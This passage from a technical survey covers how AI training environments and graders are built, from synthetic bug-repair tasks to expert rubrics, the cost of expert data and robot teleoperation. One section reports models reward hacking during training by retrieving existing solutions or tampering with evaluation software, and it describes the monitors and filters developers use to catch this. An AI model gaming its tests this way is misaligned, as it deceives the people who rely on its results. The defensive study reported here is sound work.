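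Few changes survive this process. *SWE-Next* (2026) started with 102,582 before-and-after pairs from 3,971 repositories and ended with 2,308 tasks, or about 2%. Old software is also hard to install. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent-driven system that raised the success rate for building environments from 16.5% to 57.2% and produced over 100,000 of them in 12 programming languages. The report warns that a careless check can pass an environment in which the intended tests never ran.

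Agents can also supply missing tests. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) started with six million pull requests, from which a model selected one million. Agents then built the environments, wrote the task descriptions, and wrote tests where the original programmers had left no suitable ones. In such cases the code still comes from people, but a model writes the grader.

### Breaking code that works

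In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) avoided most of the installation work by installing the current version of each project once and then creating hundreds of bugs in it. An agent worked out how to install each project and run its tests, and a person checked the instructions. They made the bugs in five ways and kept each one that caused at least one passing test to fail.

| How the bug was made | Share that broke a test | Tasks | Score after training on this type |
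|---|---|---|---|
| A program combined several smaller bugs | 96.9% | 10,092 | – |
| A model inserted a bug into a function | 56.0% | 17,887 | 5.7% |
| A program altered the code, for example by removing a loop | 40.2% | 15,641 | 8.6% |
| A model rewrote a function from its description | 35.0% | 4,173 | 8.8% |
| A model undid an earlier pull request | 33.8% | 2,344 | 9.2% |

The last column shows a small model's scores after training on an equal number of successful repairs of each type. The margin of error is nearly two points, so only the 5.7% score clearly differs from the others. Asking a model directly for a bug was an effective way to break tests, but it produced the least useful training data, perhaps because those bugs typically changed only three lines.

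The 50,137 tasks from 128 repositories cost $1,360 and took one researcher about 20 hours. That is under three cents per task, whereas most suppliers of training tasks charge $200 to $2,000 each, according to Barber and Denain. The total includes model-written bug reports for only about 10,000 of the tasks, but at the quoted 2.5 cents each, reports for the rest would have added about $1,000. The model-written reports worked about as well in training as the original human-written ones.

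Yang and colleagues still needed a stronger model to solve the tasks, so their method was distillation, with tests filtering the examples. They fine-tuned an open Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on 5,016 successful repairs by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Qwen model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems screened by people, rose by 33 points to 40.2%. Claude scored 58.2% with the same agent software.

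### One model that plants bugs and repairs them

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) used one model from Meta in two roles, without a stronger model.

1. As the bug planter, the model explores a repository, finds out how to run its tests, and damages the code by deleting parts of it or reversing past changes.
2. It also removes or weakens some tests, so that the remaining ones no longer reveal the bug.
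3. A program checks that the damage really makes passing tests fail and that every altered file contributes to the bug.
4. As the repairer, the model receives the damaged code and the tests that the planter took out, and tries to make everything pass.
5. Reinforcement learning uses the results of both roles to train the same model.

The planter gets −1 for an invalid bug and −0.8 for a valid one that the repairer always or never fixes. Otherwise, if s is the share of attempts that succeed, its reward is

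1 − 1.8s.

The planter gets a reward of 0.82 for a bug that the repairer fixes one time in ten, but only 0.1 for one that it fixes half the time. The planter therefore learns to make bugs that the repairer can fix, but only rarely. The researchers also turned failed repairs into new bugs, which resemble the mistakes programmers make.

The model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training it outperformed a version trained in the same environments on human-written problem descriptions and tests, even though it had never practised on written bug reports. The model needed some encouragement to plant varied bugs, because when simply told to plant bugs it settled into trivial one-line changes. Training on a fixed stock of earlier bugs also worked less well than continuing to plant new ones.

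People still supplied most of what made the grading reliable. The planter had to use test files that already existed in the repository, and the original working code proved that each bug had a solution. The results show a moderate gain for one model on repairs to existing software, though Wei and colleagues present the method as a first step towards superintelligent software agents.

*SWE-growth* (2026) brings back a teacher. One model plants bugs and another, the student, repairs them. A third model, which doesn't change, attempts each repair with the same budget as the student. This presumably helps separate bugs the student has yet to learn to fix from bugs that are unreasonable.

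### Learning to use a screen

Some agents operate a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. They have no source of training data comparable to GitHub, because people rarely record what they click, let alone why. ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the company collected such records and then used its own model to add to them.

The seed data included online tutorials, videos and existing demonstrations. ByteDance also installed recording software on annotators' own computers and asked them to think aloud as they worked. An earlier trial had asked people to add explanations afterwards, but it failed because they could rarely reconstruct what they had been thinking. Experts demonstrated complex tasks, while novices attempted unfamiliar ones, which showed how people explore and recover from mistakes.

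Each cycle then starts with the latest model attempting new tasks. A validation step sorts the trajectories, which are full records of the model's inputs, reasoning and actions. Good trajectories go into the data for supervised fine-tuning, and weaker ones go into the data for continual pre-training, an earlier stage meant to give the model broad knowledge. The developers retrain the model on the updated data, then apply reinforcement learning, and the resulting model generates the next batch of trajectories.

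Unfiltered model output can cause model collapse, but the risk from training on failed attempts is probably smaller here because records of computer use make up only a small part of the pre-training data, and the demonstrations the model learns to imitate most closely come from the better group.

People also remained involved through live sessions, in which the latest model proposed its next action with a reason and an annotator either accepted or replaced the action. The corrections therefore covered situations the current model actually got into, which recordings of skilled users might never include.

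Grading depended on the task. In simple browser games, a script read the score. For questions with a known answer, a language model compared the agent's answer with the reference. For open-ended tasks on websites, UI-TARS-2 graded attempts itself, using the text record and last five screenshots of each attempt. It had first received extra training on human-labelled examples of judging. In the final cycle, reinforcement learning raised its score on Online-Mind2Web, a test with 300 tasks on real websites, from 83.7% to 88.2%.

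### Agents that run more of the loop

Alibaba's *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), published ten months later, describes a system that leaves much more of the work to models. Strong general-purpose models list an application's functions and the skills it requires, then write tasks, set up the necessary files and accounts, and write programs to check the results. After each round, an analysis agent reads the failed attempts and separates the model's own mistakes from faults in the task, the environment or the grader. The system then turns the most important weaknesses into goals for the next round. People design and oversee the system, and intervene when something needs changing.

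Writing a reliable checking program remained slow, even for strong models, so the developers used two kinds of grader. For supervised fine-tuning, a model judge picked out the useful steps from each attempt, including those where the agent reconsidered a mistake and recovered from it, so even a failed attempt could supply good examples. The resulting model was at least as good as one trained on complete attempts that had passed a checking program. The developers reserved the checking programs for reinforcement learning, which they say needs more precise information about whether a task succeeded.

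The sandbox can run up to 10,000 environments at once. Its simulated phones leave out pop-ups, permission requests and unreliable networks, so Alibaba added over 100 real phones with more than 150 applications. When an attempt on a phone fails, a model judge decides whether the agent or the phone caused the failure, so that training doesn't penalize the agent for a broken connection.

### How far a small model can follow its teacher

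In *Agentic Qwen*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small tool-using models in rounds, making the tasks harder each round by adding branches. In a harder version of a flight-booking task, every flight might be sold out, or a simulated customer might demand a cash refund when entitled only to a voucher. One larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the harder tasks, played the customer, simulated the tools and graded the results.

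The average scores over seven groups of test tasks were as follows.

| Model | Before training | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, 8 billion parameters | 23.8 | 47.4 |
| Larger model, 30 billion parameters | 36.2 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, the teacher | 52.0 | – |

Lyu and colleagues stopped there because the students were approaching their teacher's performance, which suggested that more rounds would bring diminishing returns. This is to be expected from a loop that discards any new task the teacher cannot solve. The teacher's performance is not a strict limit, since the 30-billion-parameter model beat it in three of the seven groups, but the method has no obvious way to go much further without a better teacher.

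### CUA-Master and its annotator

In *CUA-Master*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid such a limit by bringing in outside material. They searched YouTube, TikTok and Bilibili for tutorials on more than 650 applications, and a separate model, the "annotator", turned the videos into training data.

1. The annotator scores each video from 0 to 5 for how clearly it shows someone using software, and divides the useful ones into separate tasks.
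2. A program looks for moments when the narrator mentions an action, such as clicking, at about the same time as the screen changes. The annotator then works out what the person did.
3. The annotator breaks the tasks into small reusable operations and combines these into new tasks, each with its own checking program. The researchers control the difficulty by choosing the number of operations and applications.
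4. An agent attempts the new tasks in real software. If it fails, the annotator finds the first wrong step and describes the problem without giving the solution, and the agent resumes from a saved state just before that point.

On difficult tasks that combined 40 operations across three applications, 49.8% of attempts eventually succeeded when the agent could resume from a saved state, compared with 14.6% when it had to start again each time.

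The researchers trained a model with 27 billion parameters in three rounds of supervised fine-tuning, adding 63,000, 38,000 and 14,000 tasks. After each round, they analysed the model's failures and collected more data on its weak points. They finished with reinforcement learning on about 12,000 tasks. Two of the four benchmarks below use only the screen, while WeaveBench and Agents' Last Exam also allow typed commands.

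| Benchmark | Starting model | CUA-Master | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld Verified | 54.6 | 80.2 | 86.3 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 0.8 | 36.9 | 64.2 |
| WeaveBench | 13.5 | 43.9 | 55.7 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 1.3 | 25.0 | 28.3 |

Scores on OSWorld Verified and WeaveBench rose by more than 25 points over the rounds. By then, supervised fine-tuning was producing smaller gains on the simpler tasks. The final reinforcement learning stage added about 15 points on each of the other two benchmarks.

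These gains are large but don't isolate the effect of the loop. Each round of fine-tuning started again from the original model and used all the data collected so far, so later versions had more examples as well as better-chosen ones. Qwen-3.8-27B, a newer general-purpose model of the same size, matched CUA-Master on the two screen-only benchmarks, though it did worse on the other two.

Yu and colleagues also varied the annotator and found that stronger annotators consistently produced larger gains. Performance still improved when each round's newly trained model annotated for the next round, but the researchers call these gains "relatively limited". They list dependence on capable annotators as one of the method's two main limitations.

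### Self-sufficiency and distillation

Self-play worked well for Wei and colleagues without a stronger model, while CUA-Master improved only a little when it labelled its own data. The most likely reason is that existing tests checked the code in the bug-repair experiment, so the grading didn't depend on how strong the model was. CUA-Master's annotator had to infer people's actions from a video, write new tasks and write the programs that graded them, so a weaker annotator makes both the tasks and the grader worse.

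The comparison is loose because the two projects used different models, tasks and training methods. Wei and colleagues also compared self-play with human data but not with distillation, so a good teacher might have helped their model even more.

The weak result of self-labelling matters most to the company with the strongest model, because it has no better model to learn from. This is a reason to invest in graders that don't depend on the model's own judgement.

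### Passing the tests without doing the work

A test suite is independent of the model's judgement, but it is still open to reward hacking. A model might look up the published solution or find the finished repair in a later version of the code. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a training environment. One founder said checking for such weaknesses takes "many many iterations". Reward hacking remained a top concern even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

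*The Verification Horizon* shows which shortcuts training is likely to encourage. An automated review examined a Qwen model's attempts at coding tasks after the developers had closed the obvious loopholes. Overall, 60% of attempts passed. Among the 4% in which the model retrieved an existing solution, 72% passed, so reinforcement learning would tend to make this behaviour more common. Attempts in which the model interfered with the evaluation software passed 41% of the time. The model may have been more likely to try this when it was stuck, so the lower pass rate doesn't prove that interference is ineffective.

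The Qwen team had already removed later changes from the repositories' histories and cut off internet access where a task didn't need it. They then added a model that screens out badly designed tasks and a monitor that examines how the agent reached its solution. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the rate of problems solved by hacking fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, while the rate solved legitimately rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. If the two rates can be added, the total fell from about 69% to 61%, so a developer who tracked only the total would have thought the model had got worse.

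Other developers try to find weaknesses before training starts. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a "hack agent" that probes each environment for leaked solutions and other flaws. Its developers also turned early cases of cheating into training examples intended to discourage it, and kept auditing the model's behaviour throughout training. Wei and colleagues deleted the repository's history so the model couldn't look up the answer, and restored the original test files before grading each repair.

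OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests from a pull request are also sometimes too strict, rejecting valid solutions because the programmer wrote them to check one particular change. The Qwen team found instructions that referred to private conversations and tests that expected a spelling mistake in the output. Such faults were much more common among tasks that a model never solved, so a task that looks very hard may simply be broken. Filtering out bad tasks improved the trained model on two benchmarks and made little difference on a third.

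### What maintainers reject

Even an honest solution that passes every test may not be good enough to use. The most direct evidence is *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 pull requests written by five AI models released in 2024 and 2025. Most of the pull requests had passed the benchmark's tests, and the maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written them.

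The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. To allow for differences of opinion, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure. If maintainers would accept 34% of a model's changes, for instance, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the automatic test score, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

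Some rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the original problem, even though they passed the tests. The mix of faults changed as models improved. Claude Opus 4 had far fewer solutions that failed the tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and far more whose main fault was poor code quality.

The models may still be able to write acceptable code despite this result. They had one attempt, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a change after a review, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally run. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better.

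The weakness METR found in a benchmark also matters in training. Many training tasks come from automatic pipelines, with much less human checking than the tests in SWE-bench Verified received. If a model is rewarded only for passing tests, training doesn't encourage it to write code that other programmers can easily understand and maintain.

The Qwen team is trying to grade more of what maintainers and users care about. For websites, an agent opens the finished page and tries its buttons before scoring it against a rubric. For large projects, another agent inspects the code and compares it with the specification. The team also extracts training signals from users' reactions, and reports that this improved results on one private benchmark by 13.3 percentage points.

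These graders cover more of the intended result than tests do, but they rely more on a model's judgement or on feedback that is harder to interpret. The Qwen team argues that the usual generation-verification gap is reversing for coding agents, with complex solutions now easier to produce than to check. The argument is more convincing for a whole website than for a small repair with good tests. The team expects any fixed grader to lose its value as the model improves, so developers have to keep updating the grader.

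## Professional work: expert rubrics and the rising bill for human data

A computer cannot run a test to check whether a diagnosis, a contract or a company valuation is sound. A patient may recover despite a wrong diagnosis. A badly drafted clause does no harm until someone disputes it, perhaps years later. A valuation can be compared with a sale price only when someone buys the company, and that price also depends on how well each side negotiated. To train a model on such work, developers need the judgement of professionals, who charge a lot for their time.

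Parts of office work have answers that a program can check. Barber and Denain describe a copy of the Bloomberg terminal, a financial data service, in which a model looks up the five-year growth rates of several companies and a program compares its figures with the correct ones. The program can't check whether those growth rates make one of the companies worth buying.

### One rubric, many attempts

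With a rubric, an expert does most of the judging in advance by listing what a good answer should and shouldn't contain and how much each point matters. A model can then use the list to grade thousands of answers.

Suppose a bakery owner asks for advice on a lease, and a property lawyer writes five criteria for grading the answers.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the tenant must pay for structural repairs | +8 | Met | Met |
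| Gives 30 June as the last day for notice to leave early | +6 | Not met | Met |
| Explains that the rent can go up but never down | +4 | Met | Met |
| Suggests new wording for the repairs clause | +2 | Met | Met |
| Says the deposit is refundable, which is false | −7 | Not met | Met |

The score is the sum of the points for every criterion met, divided by the 20 positive points available. Answer A gets 14/20, or 70%. Answer B includes everything the lawyer wanted but also makes a false statement that could cost the client money, so it gets 13/20, or 65%. If the lawyer had set the penalty at 5 points, B would have scored 75% and beaten A. Training favours the higher-scoring answer, so the weights affect what the model learns as much as the criteria do.

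The rubric covers only the mistakes the lawyer thought of. An answer that misread the insurance clause would lose nothing.

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train a small base model from Alibaba's Qwen family. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each question, and a smaller version of GPT-4.1 applied it to the model's answers. Each answer's reward was the weight of the criteria it met divided by the total weight of all the criteria. The researchers tested the trained model on two benchmarks with criteria from experts.

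| Training | Health test | Finance test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2% | 17.4% |
| Imitating a stronger model's answers | 30.0% | 22.2% |
| Rewards from first-draft rubrics | 30.0% | 26.9% |
| Rewards from refined rubrics | 35.1% | 30.2% |

Zhang and colleagues refined a rubric by repeatedly scoring a pool of strong answers with it, showing GPT-4.1 the two highest-scoring ones, and asking it to add criteria that distinguished them. A first-draft rubric often gives full marks to both a good answer and an excellent one, so training doesn't favour the excellent one. The researchers also calculate that a grader's errors on the best answers do far more damage than its errors on the worst. As the model improves, more of its answers get full marks, so a rubric that was good enough for a weak model can stop being useful for a stronger one.

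### How closely model graders match doctors

The health test in that experiment was HealthBench, which OpenAI built from conversations about medical problems. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) reports that it has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, and *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that 262 doctors worked on it. GPT-4.1 grades the responses one criterion at a time.

OpenAI tested whether GPT-4.1 grades as a doctor would by comparing its verdicts with doctors' verdicts on the same answers. The measure, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 1 and weights met and unmet criteria equally, so a grader can't do well by marking every criterion as met. Random guessing scores about 0.5. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, which Gumus describes as close to the agreement between doctors. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports a similar result for Gemma-4-31B, a much smaller open model. On 29,511 judgements, it scored 0.698 against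 the doctors' verdicts, while doctors scored 0.672 against one another.

The model graders therefore agree with a doctor about as well as another doctor would. But the doctors' agreement with each other is low, even though each question is as narrow as whether an answer mentions a particular warning sign, so a grader that matches one doctor may still be wrong.

In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring whether graders are right. They adapted 79 HealthBench consultations for Japan and had two doctors grade each answer independently. A group that included doctors then settled the disagreements. Nine model graders scored between 0.795 and 0.851 against the settled verdicts, and the paper notes that all of them beat the 0.756 the two doctors scored against each other.

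However, those figures were measured against different standards. Against the same settled verdicts used for the models, the two doctors scored 0.858 and 0.898, both higher than the best model. This comparison somewhat favours the doctors, because their own verdicts contributed to the settled ones. It still suggests that the best model graders come close to an individual doctor but don't do better.

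The best grader in the test was a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, running without written reasoning, and the worst was OpenAI's much more powerful GPT-6.1-Sol. Developers can't assume that the strongest model will be the best grader.

Changing the grader can also change the results. *MeditronFO* regraded one model on HealthBench with a different grader, and the model's scores moved by 6 to 12 points, up on some parts and down on another. In Gumus's test of literature-searching agents, two graders agreed on 94% of decisions, but their disagreement over one penalty, for citing an irrelevant source, changed the agents' ranking.

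### When the rubric is wrong

Even a perfect grader will produce bad training data if the rubric is wrong. Hisada and colleagues found that more than a third of the problems they corrected came from HealthBench itself, not from translation or differences between countries. One criterion deducted 8 points for sensible first-aid instructions, so a model trained on it would learn to leave them out. In another case, an answer would have gained 7 points and lost 10 for the same advice to stop taking a medicine, apparently because different doctors had written the two criteria.

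Other criteria were right in one country and wrong in another. The rubric for a consultation about chest pain, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, required the answer to give Brazil's emergency numbers. Eighteen models answered the Japanese translation three times each, and none of the 54 answers met that criterion. After the researchers substituted Japan's emergency number (119), 48 of the same answers met it. The total score for one answer by Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 0.51 to 0.84.

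Models already do much of the drafting. For the Japanese version, GPT-5.5 proposed changes to each criterion and cited Japanese sources. Specialist doctors accepted its proposal for 80.7% of the 1,030 criteria, kept the plain translation for 14.5% and rewrote 4.4% from scratch. Two more doctors, who didn't know where each criterion had come from, approved 93.6% of the results without changes. GPT-5.5 tended to add conditions and make criteria longer. It was mostly the doctors who changed weights, split up combined requirements and deleted criteria that were redundant or clinically inappropriate.

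People also have to debug rubrics. Gumus tested every criterion on an empty answer, which should meet none of them. In the first run, the grader counted the empty answer as a refusal to help in 14 of 30 cases, so he rewrote the criterion to require an explicit refusal.

### Grading a whole piece of work

Professionals often produce a file rather than a conversation. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI test made up of such work, including legal documents, spreadsheets, slide decks and engineering drawings. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work in 44 occupations. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's, without being told which was which, and chose the better one or declared a tie.

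OpenAI also turned GPT-5 into an automatic grader that makes the same comparisons. Its agreement with the experts was 65.7%, compared with 70.8% between the experts themselves, counting a tie as half agreement with a win or a loss. Tossing a coin would produce 50% agreement, so the grader's advantage over chance was about three-quarters of the experts' (15.7 points versus 20.8).

The grader agreed less with experts on work by strong OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect with evidence that models favour their own answers. Agreement was highest on work by weaker models, which is easier to tell apart from a professional's. The grader was therefore least reliable on the kind of work a company would most need it to grade when training its own best model. It also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, including some that required internet access or software written in languages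 other than Python. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts.

But those experts took an average of 109 minutes to assess a piece of work for the first time, at an estimated cost of $86. Doing the task themselves would have taken 404 minutes and cost $361. Checking therefore took more than a quarter as long as doing the work, while checking a sudoku takes a much smaller fraction of the time needed to solve it.

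GPT-5 finished the tasks 90 times faster than the experts did. But if an expert has to review each result and redo the work whenever the model's version isn't better than a human's, the whole process is only 1.12 times faster than having experts do all the work themselves.

### Whether to split the rubric

If experts are too slow, developers need to know how best to present the experts' standards to a model. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study for RAND, an American research organisation, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on answers that experts had already graded. They measured how far other graders' marks were from the experts', as a percentage of the grading scale, so lower figures in the table below are better.

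| Grader | School essays | Biology answers | Answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without expertise | 15.9% | 18.7% | – |
| GPT-4.1, whole rubric at once | 13.4% | 12.0% | 9.8% |
| GPT-4.1, rubric split up by a model | 13.6% | – | 23.5% |
| GPT-4.1, one listed item at a time | – | 14.4% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, whole rubric at once | 13.6% | 26.3% | 13.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, one listed item at a time | – | 15.5% | – |

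GPT-4.1 with the whole rubric did at least as well as the human graders, at less than a thousandth of the cost. But each subject had only three human graders, and none was an expert. Administrative assistants graded the essays, and research assistants with little training in biology graded the biology answers. After the researchers allowed for differences between individual graders, GPT-4.1's advantage in biology was small enough to be due to chance. The study supports replacing untrained graders with a model, but it provides little evidence about replacing doctors or lawyers.

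Splitting the rubric usually made the results worse. But *RubricsTree* (2026) reports that breaking health advice into a tree of yes-or-no questions raised agreement with six experts from 0.431 to 0.787, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

How the rubrics were split may explain the difference. In the RAND test, a model broke up rubrics that people had written as a whole, and a program tuned the weights on synthetic examples. That process may lose the judgement of overall quality. The biology rubrics were already lists of items, and grading the items one at a time helped the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku considerably, while GPT-4.1 could handle a whole list at once. It seems safest to ask separate questions where experts have defined separate requirements, and to leave an overall judgement whole.

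### Correcting a weak grader with expert feedback

Models learn to exploit their grader's mistakes, so the grader needs correcting as training goes on. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) measured how much expert help this takes. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan AI safety experiments. In each case, the grader was a copy of the same small model. The most effective method worked as follows.

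1. An expert grades a batch of answers and explains each grade in writing.
2. The developers train the weak grader to reproduce the expert's grades and explanations.
3. The model trains on the weak grader's scores for a few hundred steps.
4. The expert grades a batch of new answers from the improved model, and the cycle repeats.

A stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert, which made it possible to measure the improvement from having an expert grade every answer. The table shows how much of that improvement each method achieved and how many fewer expert grades it needed.

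| Method | Short stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Weak grader, no correction | 8% | 39% |
| Weak grader with rubrics based on expert feedback | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Weak grader retrained on expert feedback | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer, or 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Rewriting the rubric took little work but stopped helping after the first round, and for the experiment plans it was no better than leaving the grader unchanged. Retraining the grader worked much better, provided it learned from the written explanations. When Ye and Benton trained a grader on the expert's scores alone, the model began to exploit it within 200 steps of every update. DeepSeek's experts similarly had to mark both the verdicts and the reasons its proof grader gave.

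The savings are large, but considerable work remains. The lightest version of the method used 3,000 expert grades at the start and 1,500 more in each round. If each grade took as long as a GDPval review, the first 3,000 would take about 5,450 hours and cost about $258,000. A 1,000-word plan would be quicker to review than most GDPval work, but real experts are also less consistent than a model playing one.

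### How good the work has become

Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the original GDPval test, where experts rated 47.6% of its work as good as or better than the professional's. GDPval makes the work easier by giving the model nearly all the information it needs and asking for a single finished result. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to less than half their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

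The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects that clients paid for, and measures how often an AI agent's result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, it reported scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

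That is a sixteenfold increase in 13 months, although Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional standard on most projects. The scores don't separate out the effect of training on expert rubrics, because the models also improved at coding, using computers and working for long periods, all of which help with freelance projects.

### What developers pay for expert tasks

The market for data from human experts appears to be growing, even though models can now grade, write rubrics and do much of the work. According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. The prices below come from Barber and Denain's interviews and other sources.

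| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| One task with its grader | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| A copy of a website for training | About $20,000 |
| A high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| A supplier's contract | Often six or seven figures per quarter |

A buyer that wants exclusive use of a task or environment pays four to five times as much.

Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train and test models, raised $750 million in November 2026 at a valuation of $20 billion. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), its chief executive, Brendan Foody, says its network includes more than five million experts. The investment is a bet that demand for human expertise will last, but it doesn't measure what customers are spending, and some of the money went towards buying shares from employees.

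Foody also writes that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on employee salaries. He doesn't say whether those salaries include what Mercor pays its experts. If they don't, the ratio mainly reflects how Mercor's own staff work and is little evidence that models are replacing the experts.

These sums are still small compared with the cost of computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research and development computing in 2026. They also cite an estimate by Mechanize, which builds training environments, that developers spend around $2,400 on computing per reinforcement learning task. At that rate, a developer that saves a few hundred dollars by buying a badly designed task may waste several times as much on computing.

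### Why the bill is rising

Cheap grading makes a good task more valuable. Barber and Denain's interviewees mention making 64 or 128 attempts at a task. If experts reviewed 128 attempts at GDPval's average cost of $86 per review, one task would cost about $11,000, and few developers would pay that for thousands of tasks. With an automatic grader, they can pay an expert up to $2,000 to design the task and its rubric, then grade any number of attempts for little more than the cost of computing. Automation lowers the cost per graded attempt, but it also gives developers a reason to buy many more tasks, so their total bill can rise.

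For the early chat assistants, people mostly wrote answers or chose between them, but experts now sell tasks with rubrics. Each task costs far more than a single choice between answers because the expert has to anticipate many possible answers and close off the easy ways to cheat. This explanation may become less true over time, since the Japanese doctors accepted most of GPT-5.5's drafts, and Zhang and colleagues used rubrics that no expert had written.

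Tasks also become less useful as a model improves, and harder ones have to replace them. One person told Barber and Denain that a task might be discarded once a model succeeds on about 70% of attempts, because there is little left to learn from it. Scale AI, a large supplier of training data, reports growing demand for doctoral-level problems, some of which take two or more experts to solve. At least three people work on every item. The need for harder tasks fits the evidence from Zhang and colleagues, and from Ye and Benton, that rubrics and graders also need updating as a model improves.

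Developers are also moving into new kinds of work. Barber and Denain found that mathematics and coding came first, and that tasks such as filing expense reports and updating customer records are now a major area of growth. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 tests of AI agents with the tasks in 923 American occupations. Only 208 of those occupations have at least one task covered by five or more test questions. The tests cover 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. They cover many of the tasks lawyers do, but very few of those done by legal secretaries or court clerks.

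The map probably exaggerates the gap. Mercor selected the 29 tests, limited the number from each field and left out those that models had already mastered. Private training data may also cover work that no public test does, and Mercor benefits if customers believe much work remains. But the Japanese version of HealthBench shows that even a field that looks well covered still needs experts, because each country has its own medicines, guidelines and emergency numbers.

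More companies are also buying expert help. Foody says large technology companies, developers of open models, makers of AI applications and Fortune 500 companies are among those adopting services that Mercor first built for the leading laboratories. Many want models trained on their own procedures, which a general supplier's existing tasks can't teach. Rival laboratories may also pay separately for similar exclusive tasks. More buyers and duplicated work would raise total spending even if each customer needed less expert help than before. However, the evidence comes mainly from a seller of these services. Barber and Denain also report that laboratories are doing more of this work themselves, partly to keep their training priorities secret. That makes spending harder to see from outside.

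### Checking the experts

Finding experts is easier than making sure their work is good. One founder told Barber and Denain that maintaining quality while expanding was the main bottleneck. Another interviewee worried that contractors might be using language models to do their work. A developer would then be paying expert rates for synthetic data, possibly from a model weaker than the one it wanted to train.

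Suppliers now use models to check people's work. In Scale AI's system, two models solve a problem separately. If they disagree with each other or with the expert's answer, they debate, and a third model decides whether the answer is correct. On the company's hardest private problems, the system caught 82% of wrong answers, compared with 23% for a single model. But the share of correct answers that it wrongly flagged also rose, by an average of 29 percentage points across the tests.

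Scale AI also gave experts hints from the system while they worked, without telling them the answer. Only 15% of the experts engaged with the hints, but 87% of those who did corrected a wrong answer. The company kept a final human check, and it runs software to detect whether contributors have submitted a model's output as their own.

Rising demand overall doesn't guarantee steady work for any one expert. Once a model succeeds at most of the tasks in a specialty, the developer has little reason to buy more, so the project may end for the experts who wrote them.

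## Robotics: when each attempt takes real time

A language model can make many attempts at a legal task at once, but a robot learning to fold shirts has to pick up and fold each one at the speed of its motors. Someone then has to put the shirt back in the basket. Judging the attempts is the expensive part of training for professional work, while in robotics making the attempts is slow and expensive too.

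### Seed data by remote control

Many recent robots run on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually build it from a model that has already learned from the internet what objects such as shirts look like. But the internet has almost no record of the movements a robot must make. A video of someone folding a shirt doesn't contain a robot's joint angles, motor commands or touch-sensor readings.

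People therefore supply many of the first examples by remote control. In one common arrangement, an operator moves a pair of "leader" arms and the robot's arms copy them, while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and commands. Recording an hour of demonstrations occupies both the operator and the robot for at least an hour, plus the time to reset the scene after each demonstration.

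*Physical AI* (2026), a survey from Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives the sizes of the main robotics datasets. DROID, a public dataset, has 76,000 demonstrations from 564 scenes. The demonstrations average about 17 seconds and total only 350 hours. Companies have used much more data. Generalist AI reported in 2025 that it had trained on more than 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need 135 years to record that much.

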